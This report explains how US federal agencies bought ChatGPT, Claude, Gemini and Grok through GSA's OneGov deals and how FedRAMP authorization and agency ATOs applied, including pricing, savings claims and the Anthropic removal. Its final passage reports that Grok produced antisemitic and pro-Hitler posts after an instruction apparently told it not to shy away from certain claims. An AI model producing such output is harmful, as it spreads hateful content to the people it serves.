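# The GSA OneGov agreements for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and the role of FedRAMP

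## How a federal agency buys an AI service and gets permission to use it

In August and September 2025 the US General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central purchasing agency, signed agreements with four AI companies. The agreements let federal agencies buy OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini for Government and xAI's Grok for a dollar or less per agency. All four are part of OneGov, a programme GSA began in April 2025 to negotiate software prices for the whole government as one customer.

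An agency that gets a low price on an AI service still needs permission to use it. ChatGPT and its rivals are cloud services, so whatever a civil servant types or uploads goes to computers outside the agency's control. Federal law therefore requires a security process in addition to the purchase. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews a cloud service once so that each agency doesn't have to repeat the same work. An agency official must also sign an authority to operate (ATO), a formal decision to accept the risk of running a system. Because GSA houses both OneGov and FedRAMP, people can easily mistake a GSA deal for a GSA security clearance.

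The pressure to move quickly comes from the White House. *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, calls for faster adoption of AI in government. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had issued memoranda on how agencies should use and govern AI (M-25-21) and how they should buy it (M-25-22). GSA cites the plan and both memoranda on *Buy SI*, the page where it lists its AI offers. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term President Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to use instead of "AI", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

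### The purchase

GSA's main buying tool is the Multiple Award Schedule (MAS), a standing catalogue of contracts with commercial sellers. GSA negotiates terms and ceiling prices with a company once, and any agency can then order on those terms without running a full competition. According to GSA (2026), state, local and tribal governments can use the catalogue too.

An agency doesn't have to buy a listed product. GSA's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the schedule contracts as "indefinite delivery, indefinite quantity", which means that GSA and the seller agree on prices and terms but not on how many orders will come or from whom. The seller still has to find an agency that wants the product and has money for it. For orders above $15,000, the agency must get quotes from at least three schedule sellers, according to PolicyRisk, a digest of regulations that is not the best authority on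 the threshold.

Many software makers sell to the government through resellers such as Carahsoft. The reseller holds the schedule contract, takes the agency's order and supplies the maker's licences. GSA directs buyers of Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok to resellers. Perplexity, a smaller AI company on the same list, sells through GSA's online store.

Under OneGov, GSA uses the whole government's buying power to negotiate one price with the maker, and agencies order at that price. Robles (2026), in *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI*, reported that by August 2026 the programme's savings had passed $1.6 billion and GSA had extended some of the deals. That figure depends on the price used for comparison, and few large customers pay list price for software. In October, GSA signed its first direct OneGov contract with a small business, the Maryland firm (US)AI,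 according to Konkel (2026), in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*. (US)AI is different from USAi, GSA's own AI platform.

GSA also writes contract terms. Around 1 October 2026, it issued a clause for AI purchases as a deviation from the standard procurement regulation. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) found that some earlier commenters were relieved to have the clause but still worried about how it would work in practice.

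A vendor does not always need FedRAMP approval to win an order. In July 2026 the Department of Veterans Affairs told its staff, in *FedRAMP and Cloud Procurement Clarification* (2026), not to require an existing FedRAMP certification from companies that compete for its contracts. The department kept every security requirement that applies before a system goes into operation. GSA's rule for AI buyers appears stricter because it requires cloud providers to have FedRAMP authorization or be "in the process of obtaining" it. But the second option gives vendors a lot of leeway, since they can be in that process for a long time.

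### What the law requires

FedRAMP operated under an administrative memo from 2011 until Congress passed the FedRAMP Authorization Act in December 2022. *Roles and responsibilities of agencies*, a section of the U.S. Code, sets out what agencies must do. Before starting a FedRAMP authorization, an agency must check whether the service already has one. It must reuse the existing assessment as far as practicable, presume that the assessment is adequate, and send GSA a copy of the resulting authorization to operate (ATO) letter. The head of an agency can still require further assessment by showing a "demonstrable need". These provisions expire on 23 December 2027.

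The Act leaves OMB to define which services need FedRAMP authorization. OMB's memorandum M-24-15, *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (2024), requires an agency to obtain and maintain this authorization for any cloud service that collects, processes or stores federal information on the agency's behalf, unless a listed exclusion applies.

FedRAMP does not enforce these rules. Agencies that ignore them answer to OMB, inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, according to FedRAMP's *Federal Agencies*. The presumption of adequacy seems to have been weaker in practice than in the statute. Federal News Network's *CIO council building list of ‘top-tier’ services amid FedRAMP reforms* reported that in September 2025, nearly three years after the Act, federal chief information officer Greg Barbaccia was still working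 on what he called "cultural things" and urging agencies to trust one another.

### The traditional route through FedRAMP

The traditional route is called Rev5, after the fifth revision of the catalogue of security controls it uses. It begins with a sponsor, an agency that wants the service enough to back the vendor's review. Vendors without a sponsor have been unable to complete this route, which is hard on companies whose services no agency has tried yet.

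An independent assessor then tests the service against the controls, which come from SP 800-53, a publication of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For the lowest of the three traditional levels, FedRAMP (2026) lists about 155 controls in 18 families. They cover matters such as multi-factor login, penetration testing, backups, fire protection and the screening of the vendor's staff. Under the 2026 rules, a vendor at that level must apply with an assessment less than three months old or have the assessor update an older one.

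The sponsor reads the results and has the vendor fix anything it finds unacceptable. If the sponsor's official accepts the remaining risk, the sponsor signs an ATO letter. On this route, FedRAMP reviews the package only after this first agency has given permission. It then settles technical problems with the vendor and makes its own decision. FedRAMP's older guidance followed the same order.

After approval, the public FedRAMP Marketplace lists the service as approved. The Marketplace also lists services still under review, so buyers need to check a service's status. The vendor continues to send monitoring reports, and each additional agency that wants the service uses the completed package to issue its own ATO.

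When OMB issued its memorandum in July 2024, authorizations took more than a year on average. In August 2025 GSA put the time at about five weeks, without saying which of these steps that covers. FedRAMP made that progress in a year of reduced staffing. Its director, Pete Waterman, said headcount had gone from 80 to 28, Federal News Network reported. A newer route, FedRAMP 20x, is replacing Rev5. It relies on automated evidence and needs no sponsor. The last day for new Rev5 applications is 11 June 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026).

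### Impact levels and certification classes

Agencies rate their own systems by how much harm would result if outsiders read the information, someone altered it, or the system went down. Low means limited harm, Moderate means serious harm, and High means severe or catastrophic harm. Each of the three risks gets its own rating, and the highest one sets the level for the whole system. A chatbot that answers questions about published forms might rate Low, while one that reads benefit claims would probably rate Moderate.

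Until 2026 FedRAMP approved services at the same three levels. Its Consolidated Rules of June 2026 replaced the levels with four classes and changed the term for FedRAMP's approval from "authorization" to "certification", to avoid confusion with an agency's ATO. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) describes both changes. The last column below summarizes what FedRAMP presumes each class to be adequate for.

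| Harm from a breach | Level of the agency's system | Nearest class | Adequate for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | (no separate level) | A | Pilots, testing, public information, very few users |
| Limited | Low | B | Most Low systems; some higher ones with added safeguards |
| Serious | Moderate | C | Most Low and Moderate systems; some High ones with added safeguards |
| Severe or catastrophic | High | D | Most systems at any level |

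The classes correspond only loosely to the impact levels, and FedRAMP warns agencies not to treat them as one-for-one replacements. An impact level describes what the agency stands to lose, while a class describes how much evidence the vendor has promised to supply and how often. A company with excellent security may stop at Class B because the reporting for Class C costs more than its government sales justify. An agency with a Moderate system therefore cannot assume that a Class C service is sufficient, and it may be able to use a Class B service if it adds its own protections.

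### Where an agency decides for itself

FedRAMP certifies cloud services, but every agency must still authorize its own system, which includes the service as one component, whether or not the service is certified. FedRAMP tells agencies never to write an authorization to operate (ATO) for the cloud service alone, although the Rev5 rules still call for an ATO from the sponsor "for the cloud service offering".

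An agency can also authorize a service before FedRAMP does, as sponsoring agencies routinely do. OMB's memorandum also allows temporary authorizations, under which agencies can try a new service for up to twelve months, or longer if the vendor is by then in process for full approval. An agency could therefore lawfully use a product that was missing from the list of approved services, though neither route is a lasting substitute for FedRAMP.

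Some uses need no FedRAMP approval. OMB excludes search engines, social media, systems that serve a single agency, and minor services whose compromise would pose negligible risk. FedRAMP groups public chatbots with search engines, naming ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, provided that staff enter only public or non-sensitive information. Whether FedRAMP applies depends on how an agency uses a product, so it covers a coding assistant that works on a private repository but not one that works on the agency's public code.

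For doubtful cases, FedRAMP gives agencies a set of questions. Will the service handle sensitive federal information? Does the agency have to administer accounts centrally? Will the service connect to the agency's security systems, such as single sign-on? Could other agencies be expected to use it too? FedRAMP applies if every answer is yes and doesn't if every answer is no. If the answers are mixed, the agency alone decides. For the products in the OneGov deals, most answers would probably be yes, since they are business versions with central administration and GSA offered them to the whole government. The exclusion is more relevant to an employee using a public chatbot in a browser.

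### One agency, from order to first use

A hypothetical agency of 1,000 staff wants a chat assistant to summarise letters from the public and draft replies. The letters contain names, addresses and complaints. The use is clearly within FedRAMP's scope, and the security office rates the system Moderate.

The contracting officer finds the offer on GSA's page, contacts the reseller and places the order. In 2025 the order would have cost a dollar or less. Ordering can be quick because GSA has already settled the price and most of the terms. The order stalls if the agency's lawyers object to a term, or if the vendor charges by use and nobody has budgeted for a bill that grows as staff use the service more.

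The agency now has licences that nobody may use on the letters. It also took the steps in the wrong order, because FedRAMP's *Initial Agency Authorization* has agencies define the work and the protections it needs before they compare certified services. An agency that started from a one-dollar offer finds out whether the product fits only after accepting it.

The worst delay comes at this step, if the vendor has no certification. The agency can wait, choose another product, or become the sponsor, which means working through a full security assessment with the limited security staff of a 1,000-person organisation. Meanwhile, it may be able to run a short pilot on public documents, if its own policy allows one. It has to define the users, data, end date and prohibited uses beforehand, and all the rules on authorization, privacy and records still apply.

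If the service has FedRAMP certification, the agency's security office checks that the certification covers the features the agency wants, because the assessor may not have examined some of them, such as file upload. The office then connects the assistant to the agency's login system, sends activity logs to the agency's security monitoring, and sets how long the vendor keeps the text. If the service can't supply the logs, the project stops until someone finds a workaround.

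Next, the agency tests its set-up, writes a security plan for its own share of the work, and lists the risks that remain. These documents go to the authorizing official, who can refuse to sign even if the service has a FedRAMP certificate. The time this takes varies. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which is trying to speed up the process, attached a memo titled "Authorization to Operate (ATO) in 60 Days" to its procurement memo.

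The signed ATO names the approved use, the information allowed in the system and the required settings. The agency sends FedRAMP a copy, and employees can start using the service for the approved purpose.

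## What the four agreements offered and what replaced them

On 5 August 2025, GSA added ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to the Multiple Award Schedule. The listing saved agencies months of negotiation over terms, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Get Approval for Civilian Contracts* (2025). The very low prices came from separate OneGov agreements over the next seven weeks. OpenAI signed first, a day after the listing, and xAI signed last.

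| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 6 August 2025 | 12 August 2025 | 21 August 2025 | 25 September 2025 |
| Price per agency | $1 | $1 | $0.47 | $0.42 |
| Product | ChatGPT Enterprise | Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government | Gemini for Government | Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast |
| Eligible buyers | Federal agencies | Federal agencies in all three branches | Federal agencies | Federal agencies |
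| Extras | 60 days of unlimited use of advanced models; training; a user community | Technical help with setting up; new models as they came out | Enterprise search; image and video generation; the NotebookLM research tool; AI agents | Dedicated engineers; training; a path to fuller subscriptions |
| Term announced | One year | "Up to a full year" | "Valid through 2026" | 18 months |
| Last day at that price | 30 September 2026 | 31 October 2026 | 28 February 2027 | 14 March 2027 |

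The four packages differed even though their prices were nearly the same. GSA described Google's as a suite that let employees build their own AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps. The Grok offer was closer to an entry-level version, since GSA mentioned an "upgrade path" to subscriptions with more features and higher usage limits. OpenAI brought in the consultancies Slalom and Boston Consulting Group to help train federal employees, and promised not to train its models on what those employees typed, according to Government Executive's *OpenAI to give federal agencies ChatGPT access at $1 per year*. The products also differed in their security authorization.

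Anthropic's agreement offered Claude for $1 per agency, as GSA announced in August 2025 ("Access for $1 Per Agency"). *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) and *Anthropic extends $1 per user OneGov deal by a month* (Robles, 2026) instead give the price as $1 per user. The confusion may come from GSA's own website. In May 2026, its *OneGov IT* portal listed OpenAI's price as "$1 per User" too, although GSA had also announced that deal as $1 per agency. The difference is $999 for an agency of 1,000 people, which is unlikely to have changed anyone's decision.

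GSA promised "up to a full year" of Claude without naming an end date. The reseller Carahsoft later said access would expire on 30 September 2026, and GSA then changed the date to 31 October on its website. An agency that ordered in January 2026 would have had about nine months under the first deadline, which is probably why GSA wrote "up to". Congress and the courts had to approve the offer for themselves and buy through their own contracts.

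### The price example and the savings claim

Before the OpenAI deal, ChatGPT Enterprise cost $191 per user a year on the schedule. A GSA spokesperson explained the difference in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. At the old price, an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000 a year, and one with 5,000 users would have paid $955,000. Under the agreement, each agency paid $1 in total.

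In September 2026 GSA put the savings from its AI agreements at about $1.4 billion and said they had expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. That comes to about $400 per employee. GSA did not publish the baseline. The $191 price for ChatGPT doesn't account for the figure, since subscriptions for all 3.5 million employees would have cost about $669 million a year, less than half the reported savings.

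GSA could reach $1.4 billion by counting two or more products for the same employee, or by using higher list prices. It may also be counting other AI offers, such as the free first year of Microsoft's Copilot that its portal listed.

A bigger problem is that access is different from use. OpenAI reported just over a million users, including those in state and local governments. At $191 each, a million users would cost $191 million a year. Agencies also probably wouldn't have bought millions of subscriptions at full price. GSA had announced ChatGPT's place on the schedule only a day before the $1 deal, so few agencies can have been paying $191 through the schedule. The $1.4 billion is best read as an estimate of what the licences would have cost at some commercial price. Federal spending probably fell by much less.

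### A cheap trial or a costly habit

In the September announcement, Laura Stanton, then acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, gave the main argument for nominal prices. She said agencies had wanted to try new technologies "before committing to a lengthy acquisition". Geoffrey Sage of NASA's procurement office said the deals had helped his agency "prove value" and balance speed against cost, according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*.

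Agencies took up OneGov's AI offers quickly, placing more than 120 orders by May 2026. GSA said these made the tools available to about 3.4 million people. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, thought the agreements would also help at renewal, because vendors could use a year of usage data to justify their next price. He did not expect that price to be $1.

Jessica Tillipman, who specialises in procurement law at George Washington University, argued against the deals in a March 2026 paper. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* quotes her argument that a nominal price makes a purchase look exciting and low-risk, while the real costs come later. Tillipman thinks habit is a bigger problem than technical lock-in. Employees build up projects and ways of working in one product, and most stay because moving is a nuisance. She said she would "weep" if she had to destroy her own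 Claude account. When the cheap period ends, the agency has to negotiate with a vendor that knows its employees are reluctant to switch. Tillipman also pointed out that the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing, warns against below-cost entry prices.

GSA denies that OneGov creates vendor lock-in, saying that agencies can still choose their products and must still follow the usual ordering rules, including getting quotes. That doesn't really answer Tillipman, because an agency can be formally free to switch and still find the disruption too expensive.

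She was right that prices would rise. Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, said in August 2026 that they would "eventually increase", and Carahsoft told Gemini customers that they would have to renew at a per-user price. The worry about dependence on one vendor is less convincing. Four competitors were selling similar assistants for a dollar or less, so an agency could keep a second one for almost nothing. Smeltzer said some agencies had used the OneGov deals to negotiate their own contracts outside GSA, so they still had some bargaining power.

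### How GSA dropped Claude and brought it back

In February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, including Claude. The Defense Department had wanted Anthropic to remove limits on how the military could use its technology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company could not agree "in good conscience", FedScoop reported. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security, according to Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump’s directive* (2026).

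On 27 February, GSA announced that it was removing Anthropic from the Multiple Award Schedule and from its USAi platform. The statement did not mention the OneGov agreement, but Josh Gruenbaum, then head of GSA's purchasing arm, announced separately on social media that GSA had terminated it, as Nextgov/FCW's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026) reported. Removing Anthropic from the schedule was enough to stop new orders for Claude from executive agencies, because they bought the $1 offer there.

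The order affected agencies that were already using Claude. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) listed a pilot at the Office of Personnel Management and access across Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which has nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had recently used Claude to help plan a drive on Mars.

Claude returned because of a court order. On 26 March, a federal court in California issued a preliminary injunction that paused the government's implementation of Trump's directive. On 3 April, five weeks after formally removing Anthropic's technology, GSA withdrew its February announcement and said it was restoring the technology to its earlier status, including on the schedule.

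The $1 offer may have taken longer to reappear. GSA's April statement did not mention OneGov, and the agency's portal still did not list Anthropic in May. The offer was back by mid-September, when GSA's website showed an extension to the end of October. Anthropic was still in a legal fight with the Pentagon when it signed its next agreement with GSA in September.

### The prices that followed

OpenAI was the first of the four to drop the flat fee. Under the agreement GSA announced on 10 September 2026, governments get 50% off the price of tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies count to measure use. The offer was due to start on 1 October and runs to 31 December 2028. Agencies pay no platform fee and don't have to commit to a minimum order. State, local and tribal governments can buy on the same terms, which the 2025 deal did not allow.

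OpenAI also waived a licence fee of $15 per user a month (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). For 1,000 users, the fee would be $180,000 a year, nearly as much as the old schedule price. For an agency whose staff use ChatGPT lightly, the waiver could therefore be worth more than the token discount.

GSA also negotiated some protection for itself. Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), a blog post that summarises GSA's documents, lists most-favoured pricing, usage and savings data for GSA, and a checkpoint after one year. If OpenAI supplies the data, GSA will be better able to negotiate the next renewal and explain its savings claims.

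Anthropic followed on 27 October with a 40% discount, which GSA lists as lasting until January 2029. A year earlier, an agency had paid one dollar. The discount covers Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government and the interface programmers use to build Claude into their own software. State, local, tribal and territorial governments are eligible, and there is no minimum spend. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) estimates $1 billion in savings for the government. If all of that comes from the 40% discount, governments would have to buy Claude services with a list price of $2.5 billion and pay Anthropic $1.5 billion for them.

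Anthropic can expect substantial sales. The company says about 500 federal, state and local organisations use Claude, and that use across federal civilian agencies grew about 20-fold in a year, despite the removal in February.

Google has kept its price of $0.47 per agency through two extensions, first to 15 November 2026 and then to 28 February 2027. The offer had been expired for two days when GSA's website showed the second extension, according to *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026). GSA had originally announced the offer as valid through 2026, and in May its portal gave 31 December as the end date, but by August the press was reporting 30 September. The two extensions therefore give agencies only two months more than the original announcement did.

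xAI's offer is unchanged at $0.42 until March 2027. Neither Google nor xAI has announced what comes next. Google may have more reason to keep Gemini cheap, because its OneGov deal also includes 20% off its cloud services, where it can earn money from the same customers.

### A token bill for 1,000 users

With consumption-based pricing, an agency's bill is based on usage instead of the number of employees, so the same 1,000 users could cost it very different amounts depending on what they do.

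Suppose each of them sends 20 requests on each of 220 working days, or 4.4 million requests a year, and the average request contains 2,000 tokens of input, including any pasted text, and produces 500 tokens of output. The agency would use 8.8 billion input tokens and 2.2 billion output tokens. The OneGov announcements give percentage discounts but no price per token, so assume $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The input would cost $26,400 and the output $33,000, for a total of $59,400 before the discount.

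Suppose 50 of the 1,000 also use AI agents to work through long case files or computer code. Each adds 5 million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens per working day. The extra work would cost $198,000 before the discount.

| Use in a year | Before discount | With 50% off | With 40% off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests from 1,000 users | $59,400 | $29,700 | $35,640 |
| The same, plus heavy use by 50 of them | $257,400 | $128,700 | $154,440 |

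At these assumed prices, both discounted bills are below the $191,000 the agency would have paid for ChatGPT subscriptions in 2025. But 5% of the staff account for more than three-quarters of the second bill, and the agency may not know in advance who they will be. If tokens cost twice as much, the second bill would exceed $191,000 under either discount.

Analysts have raised the same concern. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) cites the research firm Gartner's warning that costs are hard to predict because vendors don't explain clearly how they count and bill tokens. Tracy Woo of the research firm Forrester warned that a small group of heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of the cost. OpenAI, by contrast, promised governments "cost predictability". GSA advises agencies to set usage limits and review consumption reports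 regularly. Limits would keep the bill within budget, but they could cut off the employees who benefit most from the tool.

A percentage discount also leaves the agency exposed to changes in the list price. The bill could rise even if the list price stays the same, because a newer model may use more tokens for the same task.

### What GSA now requires of AI vendors

GSA's AI contract clause, issued around 1 October 2026, took effect on 19 October, and GSA planned to add it to the schedule contracts in November. Contracting officers can also add it to existing contracts. The clause covers chatbots, AI agents and office software in which a language model is a material feature, if the product handles government data. It does not cover AI that a contractor uses only internally, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

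Vendors must make "reasonable efforts" to build models that answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The models must also acknowledge uncertainty when evidence is incomplete or contradictory. An earlier draft banned vendors from embedding "partisan or ideological judgments", but GSA removed that wording after criticism (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government can still run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". It can suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed the problem.

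A vendor has seven days to tell the government about a material change that makes a model significantly more biased, less safe or less accurate. This notice matters for cloud products because the vendor can replace the model while the agency's contract stays the same. The vendor has 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause. Vendors must also use their "best efforts" to vet AI subcontractors, and may give hosting and support companies only the access to government data that they need for the contract. The June draft also prohibited vendors from training models on government data, according to PubKGroup, a procurement news service. OpenAI had already made that promise voluntarily in 2025.

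The clause overrides a vendor's own policies and terms of service where they conflict with it, so a vendor can't use its standard online terms to avoid the notice deadlines or the government's right to test its models. A limit on military use like Anthropic's might conflict with the clause, depending on the wording of both.

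## Which products had security clearance when the deals were signed

Before the four deals, GSA already required cloud providers to be FedRAMP-authorized or in process. At that time, it also told agencies that AI cloud services "must" reuse an existing ATO from another agency. By February 2026, GSA had changed "must" to "should".

Most of the products fitted these rules loosely at best.

| Product | Status when GSA announced the deal |
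|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | No FedRAMP authorization; OpenAI said it was working toward one |
| Claude for Government | Ran inside an environment that FedRAMP had authorized at High for another company, Palantir |
| Claude for Enterprise | No FedRAMP authorization |
| Gemini for Government | Components authorized at High; Google was still evaluating compliance for the whole platform |
| Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast | No FedRAMP authorization; a promised "upgrade path" |

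GSA's rule applies to providers, but FedRAMP approves particular services, so Google could meet the rule through its other cloud services, whatever the status of its new AI platform. OpenAI met the rule only if working toward an authorization counts as being "in the process".

### ChatGPT Enterprise

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it was working toward FedRAMP approval at the Moderate and High levels. It was still not listed on the FedRAMP Marketplace in August, according to Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025). An earlier effort, with the US Agency for International Development as partner, ended when the Trump administration shut most of that agency. On the traditional route, a company that loses its partner agency may have to start again with another.

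Neither OpenAI nor the GSA mentioned FedRAMP when they announced the ChatGPT deal. The security paragraph in OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) contains only a promise not to train on agencies' data, which covers one risk and doesn't replace an independent assessment. OpenAI (2026) announced a FedRAMP Moderate authorization, through the newer 20x route, on 27 April 2026. By then, the one-dollar ChatGPT Enterprise offer had been open to agencies for nearly nine months.

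### Two versions of Claude

Anthropic's agreement included one product for sensitive work and one without FedRAMP authorization. GSA accurately said that Claude for Government "supports FedRAMP High workloads", but did not say who held the authorization.

Claude for Government relied on the FedRAMP authorization of Palantir, a data-analysis company with many government contracts. Palantir's FedStart programme lets other software companies run their products inside its authorized environment, and in April 2025 Palantir announced that Anthropic would join, with Google Cloud hosting the Claude application. FedRAMP had approved Palantir's main federal cloud at the High level in November 2024, according to FedRAMP's *Palantir Federal Cloud Service*. Anthropic's *Claude for government* explains that the product comes under a listing called "Palantir Federal Cloud Service – Supporting Services",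 so a security officer who searched the Marketplace for Claude could easily have missed it.

Under the arrangement, Anthropic did not have to find a sponsor, but agencies had to choose between security clearance and features. Carahsoft's *OneGov Initiative* says Claude for Government could handle law enforcement data, financial and legal data, and "controlled unclassified information", unclassified material that the government must still protect. Claude for Enterprise had web search, a research tool and connections to programs such as Slack and Microsoft 365. Claude for Government has since gained some of these features, but still has no web or mobile version. The one-dollar price covered only Anthropic's Haiku and Sonnet models in either product, not the larger Opus.

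Palantir had also said that FedStart would bring Claude up to Impact Level 5, a Defense Department standard for sensitive unclassified data. Anthropic now lists Claude for Government as not included at that level.

Claude for Enterprise, now called Claude Enterprise, still has no FedRAMP authorization, though Anthropic has applied through the 20x route. Anthropic does have a letter from an outside assessor on how the product handles controlled unclassified information. Anthropic said in an earlier FAQ that, based on this letter, the product "meets compliance requirements" for such data. The company's current page says the letter is "not a government authorization" and that customers must judge whether it is enough.

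### Gemini for Government

Google had the most experience with federal cloud security of the four companies. The head of its public sector business wrote in *Introducing 'Gemini for Government'* (Dahut, 2025) that the product included "FedRAMP High-authorized security and compliance features". In FedScoop's *Google's 'Gemini for Government' offers AI platform to federal agencies*, a Google spokesperson clarified that the individual features were authorized at FedRAMP High, but that Google was still evaluating the compliance strategy for the new platform.

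The difference matters because a FedRAMP assessment covers a system with a defined boundary. Gemini for Government could connect its tools to an agency's own data and to agents built by other companies. Each connection is a new path for information that an assessor who approved the parts separately might never have examined. Still, an agency's security office could reuse the existing assessments of the parts and concentrate on the connections, which is much less work than reviewing ChatGPT Enterprise from scratch. Google later got approval through the 20x route.

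### A challenge to the deals

Ask Sage, a company that sells its own AI platform to government, filed formal protests against the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements in August 2025. It argued that without FedRAMP authorization, agencies "cannot conduct proper risk assessments". Its third protest, against the Google deal, raised similar objections about security, pricing and competition, according to Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025).

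Ask Sage's chief executive described the products as commercial versions that hadn't been through FedRAMP. That was right about ChatGPT Enterprise and Claude for Enterprise, but not about Claude for Government. Ask Sage also overstated the consequences of lacking authorization, since an agency can assess a service itself.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears protests about federal contracts, did not rule on these questions. On 18 December 2025 it dismissed the challenge to the OpenAI deal as a matter of "contract administration", in GAO's *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), and dismissed the Anthropic protest the same day. GSA had added the offers by modifying Carahsoft's existing contract, and GAO doesn't review such changes. GAO also found that Ask Sage had no standing because it wasn't a direct bidder, according to Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's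 $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025).

### The same models in an authorized cloud

An agency that couldn't use ChatGPT Enterprise or Claude for Enterprise on sensitive data could often use the models behind them through Microsoft, Amazon or Google, which host the models in clouds that FedRAMP has already approved. Claude, for example, is available at FedRAMP High through Amazon Bedrock in Amazon's government cloud and through Google's Vertex AI.

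FedRAMP approves cloud services, and a model is only a software component inside one. The same model can therefore be acceptable in Amazon's government cloud and unauthorized in Anthropic's own commercial service. FedScoop's *Palantir, Anthropic, Google deepen ties on government AI use with Claude partnership* quotes a software industry lobbyist as saying that FedRAMP approval "really becomes a license to participate". Relying on another company's approval was the quickest way to get that license, and AI companies new to federal sales had been doing so for some time.

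However, the agency gets only a model and has to build or buy the chat application around it. It also doesn't get the dollar price, since the cloud company normally bills for each token. Amazon authorizes each model separately in its government cloud, so an agency may have to wait for the newest one. A small agency would have found this option harder, but for a large department with its own developers and an existing cloud contract, it was probably better than a dollar subscription the department couldn't use on real work.

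### GSA's shared platform

Small agencies could use USAi, which GSA launched in August 2025, the same month as the first three deals. It gave agencies one place to try models from several companies, and GSA described it as a "sandbox". When GSA signed the xAI agreement in September, USAi offered models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, but not Grok.

Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, says USAi saves agencies from authorization to operate (ATO) processes that take months (Bracken, 2026, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?*). Agencies still need their own ATOs, so they presumably save time by reusing GSA's work. USAi was free until September 2026, and agencies now pay a platform fee plus the cost of what they use.

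Agencies that rely on GSA for access to a product can also lose that access through a GSA decision. When GSA removed Anthropic from USAi in February 2026, agencies that had been using Claude through USAi lost access to it, regardless of their own security offices' views of the product.

### How one department used ChatGPT

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) made ChatGPT available to all its employees while OpenAI still had no FedRAMP authorization. HHS relied on its own approval and on limits on what staff could type into ChatGPT.

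In a privacy assessment, HHS (2025) rated the system Moderate and expected it to hold account details for 50,000 to 99,999 people. Staff submitted the assessment on 28 August 2025 and the last official signed it the next day. HHS recorded that the system did not yet have an ATO, and gave 29 August as the actual or planned date for one.

The assessment says that departmental guidelines prohibited employees from entering:

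- personally identifiable information or protected health information
- financial or procurement-sensitive information
- classified or controlled unclassified information
- internal deliberations and material from before a decision
- sensitive operational or technical information
- nonpublic information about the workforce

That leaves mostly public information. HHS also named meeting preparation, code assistance and policy guidance among the expected uses, but employees probably could not prepare for many internal meetings without typing in some of the excluded information.

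Employees then received different instructions. The email announcing the rollout said they could enter "most internal data, including procurement sensitive data", according to 404 Media's *HHS Asks All Employees to Start Using ChatGPT*. It also allowed "routine non-sensitive" personal information, a term the email didn't define. It barred Social Security numbers, bank account numbers, classified information, export-controlled data and confidential commercial information. The email would have let an employee use ChatGPT to summarise a draft contract, which the privacy assessment prohibited.

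The assessment also says ChatGPT "will train the model on personal inputs", the opposite of what OpenAI had promised for ChatGPT Enterprise. Some passages refer to "HHSGPT" and to Microsoft's Azure cloud, so staff may have copied them from the paperwork for another system. The officials who approved the assessment in two days don't seem to have checked it against OpenAI's terms.

Confusion about ChatGPT's status lasted into 2026. The *March2026 DIS Newsletter* (2026) from the Indian Health Service, part of HHS, told staff that both ChatGPT and Gemini were FedRAMP High environments. OpenAI received its own authorization a month later, and only at the Moderate level. The newsletter may have been referring to a version of ChatGPT hosted in another company's cloud, but it didn't say so. It allowed sensitive data in both tools, but not personally identifiable information or patient records.

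Data limits like these are quick and easy to introduce, but they depend on tens of thousands of people remembering them. They also rule out much of the work an agency would want the tool for. HHS (2025), the department's AI compliance plan, says the department will speed up ATOs for AI products, which would be a more lasting solution if the reviews stay thorough.

### Objections to Grok's answers

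Grok had the weakest security position of the four products, but most of the public argument was about its answers. In the summer of 2025, it produced antisemitic and pro-Hitler posts on X. Someone had apparently added an instruction to "not shy away" from certain claims, which was later removed.

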